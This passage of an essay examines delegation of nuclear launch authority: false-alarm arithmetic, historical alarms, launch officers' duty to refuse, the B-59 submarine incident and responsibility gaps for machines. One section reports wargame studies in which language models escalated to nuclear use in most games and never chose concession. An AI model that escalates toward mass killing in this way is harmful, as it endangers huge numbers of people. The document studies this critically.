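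This improvement depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently. If a single cause makes both falsely report an attack, the second report adds no evidence. The table shows what happens when a small share of the false alarms have a common cause.

| Sensors | Genuine alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1 per cent |
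| Two sensors with independent errors | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91 per cent |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 false alarms with a shared cause | 0.98 | 1.1 | 47 per cent |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 false alarms with a shared cause | 0.98 | 10.1 | 9 per cent |

Barrett gives examples of how this can happen. Equipment that handles the data after it leaves the sensors can fail, as the chip did in 1980, and make the sensors appear to agree. Or both sensors can work and detect a real rocket that is not an attack. A research rocket has a hot exhaust and a solid body, and so does an American missile carrying a conventional warhead to a target somewhere else. More sensors wouldn't help much in the second case, because the mistake is about the rocket's purpose.

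Automated launch on warning is much riskier if a single cause can trigger false alarms in both sensors. If the sensors were independent, a device that launched whenever both agreed would make one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, which is the most that the main break-even example for delegation allows. If just 1 in 100 false alarms had a shared cause, the device would make mistaken launches at eleven times that rate.

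If a crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely, an alarm on one sensor has an even chance of being genuine. But Barrett points out that a crisis also makes false alarms harder to dismiss. Operators can normally take their time over a minor alarm, but in a crisis leaders may have to decide before anyone has explained it. If the number of serious false alarms rises tenfold as a result, the chance that one is genuine falls back to 9 per cent. An officer who believes an alarm because of the crisis may therefore be making a mistake, although nobody knows the true figures well enough to be sure.

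### What people are said to add

People are said to contribute background knowledge, doubt about the sensors, and reluctance to kill.

Slemon's question about Khrushchev is the clearest example of someone using background knowledge. Nobody had connected the Soviet leader's travel plans to the radar, but they were highly relevant to how likely an attack was. Petrov used a general idea of what a first strike would look like.

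Background beliefs can also be wrong. Barrett cites declassified documents indicating that later in 1983 Soviet leaders temporarily believed a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a nuclear strike. Even Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would be risky as a general rule. An enemy trying to kill the leadership might start with a few missiles launched from close by, and an officer who expected hundreds could dismiss the attack that delegation is supposed to deter.

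Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable, and Podvig thinks this made them readier to treat odd signals as malfunctions. He also describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one centre obeyed, because staff at the others recognised the mistake.

Better equipment may make operators less likely to doubt an alarm. A person who has seen twenty false alarms will check the next one, but someone whose system has worked perfectly for fifteen years has little reason to. By the earlier arithmetic, though, that system's first alarm may still be more likely false than true.

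The evidence for reluctance to kill is much weaker. RTVI reports that Orlando counts doubt, fear and caution among the human imperfections that keep deterrence stable. But Slemon and Petrov both concluded that there was no attack, so their cases show good judgement about facts but provide little evidence of mercy. The dispute aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962 may be better evidence. Reluctance could still matter by making people demand more proof. If an attack seemed 91 per cent likely, somebody who would have to kill millions of people in response might reasonably worry about the 9 per cent chance of a false alarm.

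### Whether the record shows good judgement

The record contains only alarms that ended well. If somebody had launched after one of them, there would have been a nuclear war, and nobody would now be citing the others as evidence of good human judgement. Even without this selection effect, five cases are very few. Even if people launched after one in five serious false alarms, the chance of getting through five alarms without a launch would be 0.8⁵, or about a third.

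No one has tested whether the same people would recognise a genuine attack, either. A switch wired permanently to "do not launch" would have handled all five cases correctly, so the cases aren't evidence of skill, though they are a good argument for not launching on warning.

The mistaken alert order in the 1970s is more informative in one respect, because we know how many centres received it. Twenty-nine of the thirty were not fooled, which is impressive, but whether that is good enough depends on how the state has distributed launch authority. One gullible crew does no harm if several centres must agree to a launch, but it is enough to cause a mistaken launch if each centre can act on its own. The order was only to go on alert, however, and a crew might check an order to launch more carefully.

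The five cases also provide little evidence about panic. The people who dealt with the alarms were mostly trained warning officers, and except possibly in 1995, no national leader had to decide whether to launch. It is largely unknown how a president would behave at 3 a.m., with a few minutes to choose and a general on the telephone. The duty officers' calm is somewhat encouraging about pre-delegation, but they were deciding what to report and had no power to launch.

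Automation bias, the misplaced trust that misled the pilots in Horowitz's example, is a more specific threat. In the table's terms, a person adds a useful check only if his errors are independent of the machine's. An officer who believes whatever the screen shows will repeat the machine's errors. The state can then truthfully say it has a human in the loop, even though he provides almost no protection.

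Automation can also affect people who do not monitor warning screens. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) cites the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran, in which the US military used artificial intelligence to help identify targets. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning against relying on such assessments without properly verifying the intelligence. It is less clear that automation bias was the cause, since bad intelligence also misleads people who are not relying on a machine.

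Trusting the warnings too little is also dangerous, because officers used to dismissing false alarms could dismiss a real one. After the 1979 alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, complained that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and said he found the complacency about them disturbing. The National Security Archive describes another false alert five weeks before the 1979 alarm, when a radar in Oregon registered a space object as a submarine-launched missile and officers convened a threat conference.

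### Language models in simulated crises

Some recent research makes the decision-maker a large language model, an artificial intelligence program that learns from enormous amounts of text and responds to questions in ordinary language. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of these models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

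At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, but a rule that simulated accidents turned it into an all-out attack. Under this rule, a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen.

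GPT-5.2's behaviour also changed sharply when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. The result is still worrying for anyone who hopes that a machine would be immune to time pressure, since a response to a missile warning always has a deadline.

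Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on a much larger set of simpler questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Jensen and colleagues varied the wording and the country the model was advising to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to every model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

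The models recommended a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

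The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency may come from the test's settings, which allowed some randomness. A government could choose a setting that made the answers more repeatable, but they could still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

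The 95 per cent figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, while the figure of under 2 per cent is the share of individual answers that chose it. In Payne's study, the players made an average of about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the games and in most of the models. An opponent in Payne's study could keep escalating, and the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so some of the aggression may have been good play.

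Neither study shows that a machine would be worse than a person. Payne's had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with people's. They cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options. Both studies also tested particular versions of models that companies replace quickly. Most importantly for false alarms, they tested what a model would do in a crisis, not whether it could tell a real missile attack from a false signal such as the moon.

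### Whether a machine could judge better than a frightened person

A machine doesn't get tired or frightened. It can examine much more data than a person can, and it can instantly do the base-rate calculation, which few people could do during an alarm. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by looking at an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual behaviour in a sensor. Such software might well have identified the false alarms caused by sunlight in 1983 and a faulty chip in 1980.

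Orlando replies that artificial intelligence handles new situations badly. Some of his evidence is dated, such as the failure of an older version of ChatGPT to explain its reasoning. It is no longer safe to assume that machines lack background knowledge. The models in Payne's games reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and intended, and a current model could probably work out that five missiles would be an odd way to begin a nuclear war.

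However, a model can detect a danger and still underestimate it. In one of Payne's games, Gemini identified the risk that its opponent's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted that the opponent would stop short of one. A nuclear strike followed that turn. People make such mistakes too, but the main appeal of using a machine was that it would avoid them.

Another difficulty is that the alarms had different causes, including the moon, a training tape, a faulty chip, sunlight and a lost message. Engineers can correct each fault once they know about it, and after 1979 they made sure that training tapes could not run on the main system, but the next alarm will probably have some other cause. A machine's good score on past false alarms would be useful evidence that it could recognise the old mistakes, but would not justify the same confidence about a new one.

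Machines also tend to fail together. When the mistaken alert order went out in the 1970s, thirty crews considered it separately and one got it wrong. Thirty copies of the same program, given the same input, would probably have all made the same decision, right or wrong.

A government can use software to filter out false tracks and find broken sensors, and still leave the decision to a person. The main risk would then be automation bias. Officers might be less prone to it if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the software's output, so that the two were at least partly independent.

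It can also make people less frightened by giving them more time. Podvig thinks that the most important Soviet protection against false alarms was probably the decision not to rely on launching before any warheads had exploded. This protection does not require a person in charge. A device like Perimeter that waited for nuclear explosions and a break in communications would not have launched during any of the five famous alarms. The alarms are therefore strong evidence against automated launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against automated retaliation after an attack.

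That kind of system has its own false alarms. Barrett notes that roughly eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. American satellites registered one over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to identify it. He also imagines a crisis in which Russia has activated Perimeter and terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington, then another in the Moscow region two minutes later. The second explosion triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official inside has an hour to decide whether to launch, having felt the blast and seen on his console that all the conditions for a launch are met.

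If he knew of the explosion in Washington, he could infer that this was probably not an American attack, but he has no way to receive the news. A person in the bunker still has one advantage over a device, because he may hesitate or refuse. But he lacks most of the other advantages people had in the earlier cases. Slemon could ask where Khrushchev was, and the officers in 1979 could call the radar sites, whereas the official in the bunker has little more information than the machine.

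## The duty crew: obedience, refusal and discretion

The official in Barrett's bunker must make a decision that most launch officers never face. An ordinary missile crew is an executing crew, which checks the codes on an order and turns its keys. The officers at Perimeter's reserve post, if they had any discretion, were a deciding crew. They would have had to judge whether to launch, knowing very little and with no superior to ask. A deciding crew that holds its fire is using the authority the leader gave it, whereas an executing crew that refuses is blocking a decision somebody else has made, perhaps on better information.

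### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was a US Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in the Vietnam War. In 1973 he began training in California as a missile launch officer. As he recalled in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the course covered the checks on launch crews thoroughly. Two officers decoded each order separately and compared the results. They had to turn their keys at the same moment, and both carried pistols in case one tried to force the other. Hering had no complaint about these checks, but when the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, he realised that nobody had described a check on the person who gives the order.

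In the version given in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering waited until the end of class to ask how he could tell that a launch order came from a sane president. The instructor told him to put the question in writing. In his letter, Hering promised that he would turn his key, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would have to put blind faith in one man's judgement.

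The Air Force pulled Hering out of training about six days before graduation. Superiors told him that he should have more faith in the country's leaders and that he had no need to know. A military judge offered to tear up the letter and forget the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer. He eventually asked for a different assignment. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion, stopped him flying, cancelled his security clearance and permanently disqualified him from the programme that screens people for nuclear duties. When his appeals ran out, it ordered him to retire.

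General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, gave a less sympathetic account. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly said he would turn his keys, but always on some condition, such as that he thought the order was legal or was convinced it was morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false, and that he had only wanted to hear that some check existed so that launch officers could obey with a clear conscience.

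Somebody who asks whether there is a check higher up is looking for a reason to obey, while somebody who attaches conditions is proposing to be the check himself. Hering's letter supports his own version. But Ron Rosenbaum's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011) quotes him as saying that an officer must do what is right for the nation "despite any orders to the contrary", which is closer to what Dougherty heard. A reassuring answer would probably have satisfied Hering, but without one, his promise to turn the key may have been less firm than the letter suggested.

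The Air Force could not reassure Hering, since nobody could overrule the president. His worry was plausible. Wellerstein told Radiolab that in the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon boasted to two congressmen that he could go into the next room, pick up a telephone and have 60 million people dead in 20 minutes. Blair notes that two members of Nixon's cabinet reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before acting on any strange order from the president. Blair thinks this may have been prudent but calls it unreliable, legally dubious and a bad precedent.

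### What the codes cannot show

Matching codes can show a crew only where an order came from. The same limit applies to another check Blair describes, in which American submarines would surface to confirm an order that arrived without an earlier alert.

Whether the order is lawful depends on other facts, such as whether an attack has happened, how many civilians live near the targets and what military advantage the strike offers. A message of about 150 characters does not contain these facts, and a longer one wouldn't help much, because the crew would have to take its contents on trust. Proof that the president is sane wouldn't settle the matter either, because a sane president can order an unlawful strike.

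Blair describes a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that would require the defence secretary to confirm that an order for first use came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. This would give launch officers roughly the assurance Hering wanted. Blair warns that the check could become a formality unless lawyers drew up firm guidelines beforehand. The proposal would not help in a delegated launch, because the two officials would probably be dead or out of reach.

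### The duty to refuse

American military law lets service members presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Similarly, under the statute of the International Criminal Court, obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence, and orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A soldier can apply this rule because he can see that the people in front of him are prisoners, whereas a launch officer sees only a string of characters.

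Rosenbaum thinks the officer needs no more information to refuse, because he considers every nuclear launch genocidal. He urges anyone with a launch key never to turn it, and Hering told Rosenbaum that he agreed. The argument is strong for a large strike on targets inside cities, since the officer can be sure of killing huge numbers of civilians without knowing which cities they live in. It is weaker for a single weapon aimed at a remote base, and the crew may be unable to tell which kind of strike it is launching. An officer who believes that every launch is a crime should also resign before the next shift, because by staying he helps to maintain a threat that he thinks would be wrong to carry out.

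In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons, or threatening to, would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the court's president carried it with his casting vote.

The opinion gives an executing crew little guidance, because the case it leaves open is the one nuclear states say their weapons are for. It may give a deciding crew slightly more. Officers who have received launch authority because their government is gone may have no state left to save, and the exception would then be hard to invoke. But they would not know whether their state had survived.

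American commanders have nevertheless presented refusal as a safeguard. In November 2017, Senator Ben Cardin told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) that voters kept asking him whether a president could order a nuclear attack without any controls. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command who testified at the hearing, and General John Hyten, its commander at the time, both said publicly that the military could disobey an illegal nuclear order.

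Blair was unconvinced by the generals' promise to refuse an illegal launch order. The Pentagon would normally send the order directly to the firing crews and Strategic Command at the same time, so a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Strategic Command could withhold an order if it were standing in for the Pentagon centre. The promise also did not cover an order that was terrible but legal, and the generals did not indicate what would make an order illegal. If they did refuse, they would weaken civilian control of the military.

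That leaves the crews, who do receive the order in time to refuse it. But the Air Force ended Hering's career after he asked how he would recognise an unlawful order. A government can't reasonably count on officers to refuse unlawful orders if it removes those who ask how to recognise them.

### Whether deterrence can survive a few refusals

Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that Hering's question seemed so threatening because deterrence requires certainty that the officer with the key will turn it.

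Less depends on any one officer than this suggests. Suppose every officer in an American missile squadron has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. Both members of a crew would then turn their keys 49 per cent of the time. A launch needs two of the squadron's five crews, and at least two would turn their keys about 80 per cent of the time. An enemy would also have to consider the other squadrons and the submarines. No government would attack at those odds, so deterrence would still work with quite a few officers like Hering.

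By the same arithmetic, a conscientious officer is unlikely to stop a wrongful launch, because even widespread refusal would usually fail. But that calculation assumes that officers refuse independently. If an order arrived with no crisis and no warning of an attack, officers in many capsules might find it equally strange, and refusal is most likely to work when many people share the same doubt.

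### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of nuclear restraint by a small crew at sea comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that these torpedoes were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and that the American navy did not know they were aboard. On 27 October American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal that it should surface.

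Valentin Savitsky commanded the submarine B-59, and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of its brigade, was also on board. In the popular story, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo, the rules required the consent of three senior officers, and Arkhipov was the only one of them who refused.

Much of this account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions next to the hull, temperatures of at least 45°C and air so foul that the duty officers fell "like dominoes". After an especially large blast, Savitsky, who was exhausted and could not contact Moscow, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Orlov writes that Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political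 officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or a veto.

Burr and Blanton report that the commanders of the other submarines did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order, but those commanders were not on B-59. Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov. All three say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind.

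B-59 may have faced a second dangerous moment after it surfaced that night. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described American aircraft flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing their cannon. He said that the captain, Savitsky, could instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it. By his account, the searchlights blinded Savitsky so that he could not give any orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the shells were missing on purpose.

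Arkhipov left out his own part. He was trying to protect the navy's reputation against a newspaper article about the torpedo, so he had a reason to make the incident sound less serious. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a more alarming version in 2012. According to the National Security Archive, he said that Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But Ketov was not there, and none of Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov saw what happened on the tower.

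The historian Serhii Plokhy also describes the signalling officer getting stuck in the hatch with his searchlight. In Plokhy's book, according to The American Scholar, Arkhipov's first intervention persuaded Savitsky only to surface, and Savitsky meant to renew his order when he thought the aircraft were attacking.

Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo prepared at least once, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The evidence for a formal veto is much weaker. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists Savitsky, Arkhipov and Maslennikov as the three men whose votes counted, while National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* describes the consent rule as the usual version of the story and calls the exact details controversial. On B-130, another of the submarines, a security officer told the captain that he could not arm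 the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters. If the same rule applied on B-59, the officers could fire the torpedo but had no authority to do so, and their agreement would not have made a launch legitimate.

### What isolation, exhaustion and consent each did

The submarines' isolation increased the risk that the chase would lead to war. Arkhipov said that they had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed events through fragments of American public radio. The crews learned how close war had been only after returning home, when an admiral told them that nobody had expected them back alive. The Americans had sent Moscow their procedures for signalling to submarines, but the officers still feared that the explosions were a real attack. As with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, sending the information to a government did not ensure that it reached the people who needed it.

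The danger on the conning tower ended when someone looked and got better information. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov stopped the dive because he could see American signals. Officers in a sealed bunker would be unable to see the enemy or receive an apology from them.

Exhaustion made Savitsky angrier, and he apparently treated a guess about the war as a reason to act. Arkhipov was breathing the same air but reacted differently, so bad conditions do not affect everybody equally. Arkhipov recalled that the submarine's machinery broke down in conditions the men could still bear. Orlov thought the greatest danger was an accident caused by tired people and failing machines, rather than a deliberate launch. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and faulty equipment may have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more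 than once.

A consent rule ought to help in these conditions, but less than it would if the officers' judgments were independent. If three officers each had an even chance of agreeing to fire and decided independently, all three would agree only one time in eight. Officers who hear the same explosions and know equally little about the outside world are likely to make the same mistake, much like two sensors with a shared fault, so the real chance of agreement would be higher.

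A second officer can also encourage recklessness. Burr and Blanton recount that on the submarine B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the Communist Party's political officer. He then told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it, because the explosion would kill them too. A captain who has to win his colleagues' consent may feel he has to look brave in front of them.

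Arkhipov's presence on B-59 probably mattered more than any rule. He was senior enough for Savitsky to listen to him, and on the tower he could notice something that Savitsky had missed. A device programmed to fire after explosions near the hull and a lost link to headquarters would have fired without surfacing to check the situation.

### Whom to put in the bunker

The cases of Hering and Arkhipov support opposite approaches to recruitment. Officers chosen because they always obey cannot provide a moral check on a bad order. Choosing officers for their independence might provide that check, but it would give enormous destructive power to people whom the state expects to follow their own judgement.

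American practice has favoured obedience. Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, told Radiolab that training conditioned crews "almost like a Pavlovian dog". Removing Hering would have reinforced this, since any other trainee with the same doubt could see that expressing it had led to his removal. Obedience has also served as a moral safeguard, by allowing a president to restrain his officers. According to Wellerstein, President Truman took control of the atomic bomb after Nagasaki because he believed that the military would use any new weapon it had. He ordered that no third bomb be dropped without his permission.

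For an executing crew, the state can largely avoid the dilemma by keeping the unlock codes elsewhere, so that independent-minded officers can refuse a launch but not start one. Blair says the United States fitted locks of this kind to its bombers in 1970, its land-based missiles in 1977 and its submarines in 1997. A crew constrained this way can at worst fail to retaliate, and deterrence can tolerate some failures of that kind. The Air Force could therefore have kept a few officers like Hering at little risk.

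A crew that decides whether to launch needs to hold the codes already, because there may be nobody left to send them. Its independence is then dangerous because it could wrongly launch or wrongly refuse to. Arkhipov's willingness to contradict a captain was valuable on B-59, but an equally strong-willed officer who was convinced that war had begun might have pushed for a launch. Perimeter's requirement for a preliminary command from the leaders limited this danger only until they sent it.

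Since deterrence does not require certain retaliation, a crew that decides whether to launch should probably be made up of people who are reluctant to kill and willing to disagree with each other. Screening can't reliably identify such people, though. Nobody can know from an interview how a person will behave after a nuclear explosion has cut the telephone line, and a candidate who wants the post has an incentive to give the expected answers.

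### What two-person rules solve

A two-person rule protects against one officer who goes mad, turns traitor or misreads a message. Blair explains that it forbids any single person except the president from having access to or control over nuclear weapons. It does not protect against two officers who agree, or against an equipment flaw that lets one person do the work of two. Blair told Rosenbaum that as a young officer he had found a way to launch many missiles without authorisation; Slate gives the number as 150 in one place and 200 in another. Land-based missiles did not yet have locks at the time.

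The rule also relies on each officer being willing to report the other. In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests, partly by texting each other answers. Investigators had discovered the cheating by chance while looking into drug use. The number of officers under suspicion rose from 34 to around 90, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Some had cheated, while others had apparently known and not reported it. The Air Force later removed nine commanders from their posts.

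The scandal shows that a small, closed group can keep a secret from its superiors for a long time, even when its members' job includes watching one another. It does not show that these officers would have helped each other start a war. Sharing test answers is a minor offence that benefits everyone involved, and an officer who covers for a friend's cheating may still draw a pistol if the friend tries to launch a missile.

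Officers needed 90 per cent to pass, but commanders treated perfect scores as the way to get promoted, so the officers cheated to look perfectly compliant. This suggests that such units are more prone to conformity than to rebellion, which is reassuring about the risk of a rogue launch, but much less so about the risk that two people will turn their keys because each assumes the other has no doubts.

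A crew that decides whether to launch depends even more on its members to check one another. A third officer would help against a lone fanatic, but less against a mistaken belief that all three got from the same screen. Requiring a separate crew in a second bunker, with its own sensors, to agree would be better protection, though an attack might destroy the link between the bunkers.

### What a state owes its launch officers

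Hering became a long-haul truck driver, and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army and a volunteer on a suicide line. He told Rosenbaum that he believed he had acted properly and would ask the question again. But he also "felt shame", and for years he avoided military facilities open to him as a retired officer because he no longer felt he belonged.

The Air Force could defend taking him off launch duty if it honestly doubted that he would turn his key. What it did afterwards is much harder to defend, because doubts about whether he would launch a missile were no reason to stop him flying rescue helicopters, which he did well and wanted to do. A state that asks people to be ready to kill millions owes them a way to leave that duty without being ruined.

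The state also owes launch officers the truth about their position. The Air Force could have told Hering that nobody could overrule the president, without revealing codes or targets, and then let him decide whether to stay. "I feel I do have a need to know," he said, "because I am a human being." His argument is persuasive when the state also expects officers to refuse unlawful orders. If it holds them responsible for that judgement, it should give them what they need to make it.

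People can suffer for what a weapon does even if they played only a minor part in using it. On 6 August 1945, Claude Eatherly flew the weather aircraft over Hiroshima and reported that conditions were suitable for bombing, and another crew dropped the bomb. He later committed petty crimes and spent time in psychiatric hospitals. The philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him there in 1959. In their letters, published as *Burning Conscience*, Anders treated Eatherly's distress as a sane response to what had happened. Anders thought modern technology can make people "guiltlessly guilty" by involving them in horrors they neither intended nor could imagine.

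The journalist William Bradford Huie investigated Eatherly's life for *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) and argued that much of the story of his remorse was invented later. But Anders's general point does not depend on Eatherly's sincerity, and Hering made a similar point about himself without having launched a missile.

A crew that had to decide whether to launch would carry a heavier burden, because its members could not tell themselves that somebody better informed had made the choice. They might kill millions of people by mistake, or hold their fire and believe they had betrayed their dead families. A leader who gives them this authority should at least tell them explicitly that they may refuse without justifying it to anyone.

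Automated retaliation would spare a duty crew that choice, which is a point in its favour. But people would still have to build the device, maintain its sensors and switch it on in a crisis. They would be more like Eatherly than Savitsky, since each would do a small technical job some distance from the killing. If the device launched, they would have no moment to look back on when they could have decided against launching.

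## Who is accountable for a delegated launch

If a machine launched nuclear weapons by mistake, everyone involved might have an excuse. The technicians could say they only kept the sensors working, the designers could say the device followed its rule, and the leader who switched it on could say she never ordered an attack. If all these excuses were valid, nobody would be to blame for millions of deaths. Some philosophers think this possibility is itself a reason not to build such machines.

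### Blame, explanation and punishment

Accountability can mean three things. Someone is to blame if she did wrong and has no adequate excuse. She is answerable if other people are entitled to an explanation of what she did. She is liable to punishment if a court or a superior may penalise her for it.

A person can be answerable without being to blame. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The commander has to explain his decision and may owe the families an apology, but if he weighed the risk carefully, he did nothing wrong.

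Someone can also be punished for a mistake they took no part in. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes a US Navy captain who loses her command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler justifies this by arguing that leaders must build organisations that act responsibly without constant supervision.

A person is usually to blame for an act only if she had a choice and knew the relevant facts about what she was doing. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was reasonable. A leader who activates a launch system without asking what might set it off can't defend herself by saying she didn't know.

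### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, it is claimed, no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the decision. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the way people normally divide responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its manual specifies, the operator is responsible for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame moves to the maker. Matthias argued that some machines escape this division:

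1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does.

In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory.

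The argument does not apply to machines that run conventional programs. Matthias accepted that the programmer is responsible for all errors in such a program, because people can inspect the instructions and correct them. A device that launches when it detects nuclear explosions and a lost connection to the capital is one of these machines.

A system that kept learning on duty would be different, but Matthias also pointed out that machines that learn by trial and error have to make errors. Such errors are tolerable in a lift, but a government that let a launch system learn this way would be reckless, and the people who approved it would be to blame. A government would more plausibly train a program on simulated attacks and then stop it from changing. Some of the responsibility gap would remain even then, because a neural network does not store its rules in a form that anyone can read, and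 the program's designers might still be unable to list every reading that would cause a launch.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the responsibility gap to argue against certain autonomous weapons. He starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be put on trial.

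The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and they built it to make choices they could not predict. The commander's orders influenced its choice without determining it. The aircraft can't be responsible, in Sparrow's view, because responsibility involves being open to punishment, and only something that can suffer can be punished. He concluded that using such a weapon is unfair to its victims if nobody takes responsibility, and unfair to the officer if he takes responsibility for something he did not control.

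Sparrow allowed that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery, because the officer who fires it accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A device with a fixed launch rule is closer to the shell than to the autonomous aircraft in his example. He also thought that weapons of mass destruction already violate his first premise, since their users don't decide which particular people will die. If so, a president who personally orders a launch violates it too, and Sparrow's objection is to the weapons rather than to delegation.

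But that claim about weapons of mass destruction is doubtful. Himmelreich describes a killer with two captives who operates a machine that kills one of them at random. He didn't choose which captive would die, yet he is obviously responsible. A leader who orders the destruction of a city is in much the same position, even if she knows nothing about the people who live there.

### Responsibility for deploying the machine

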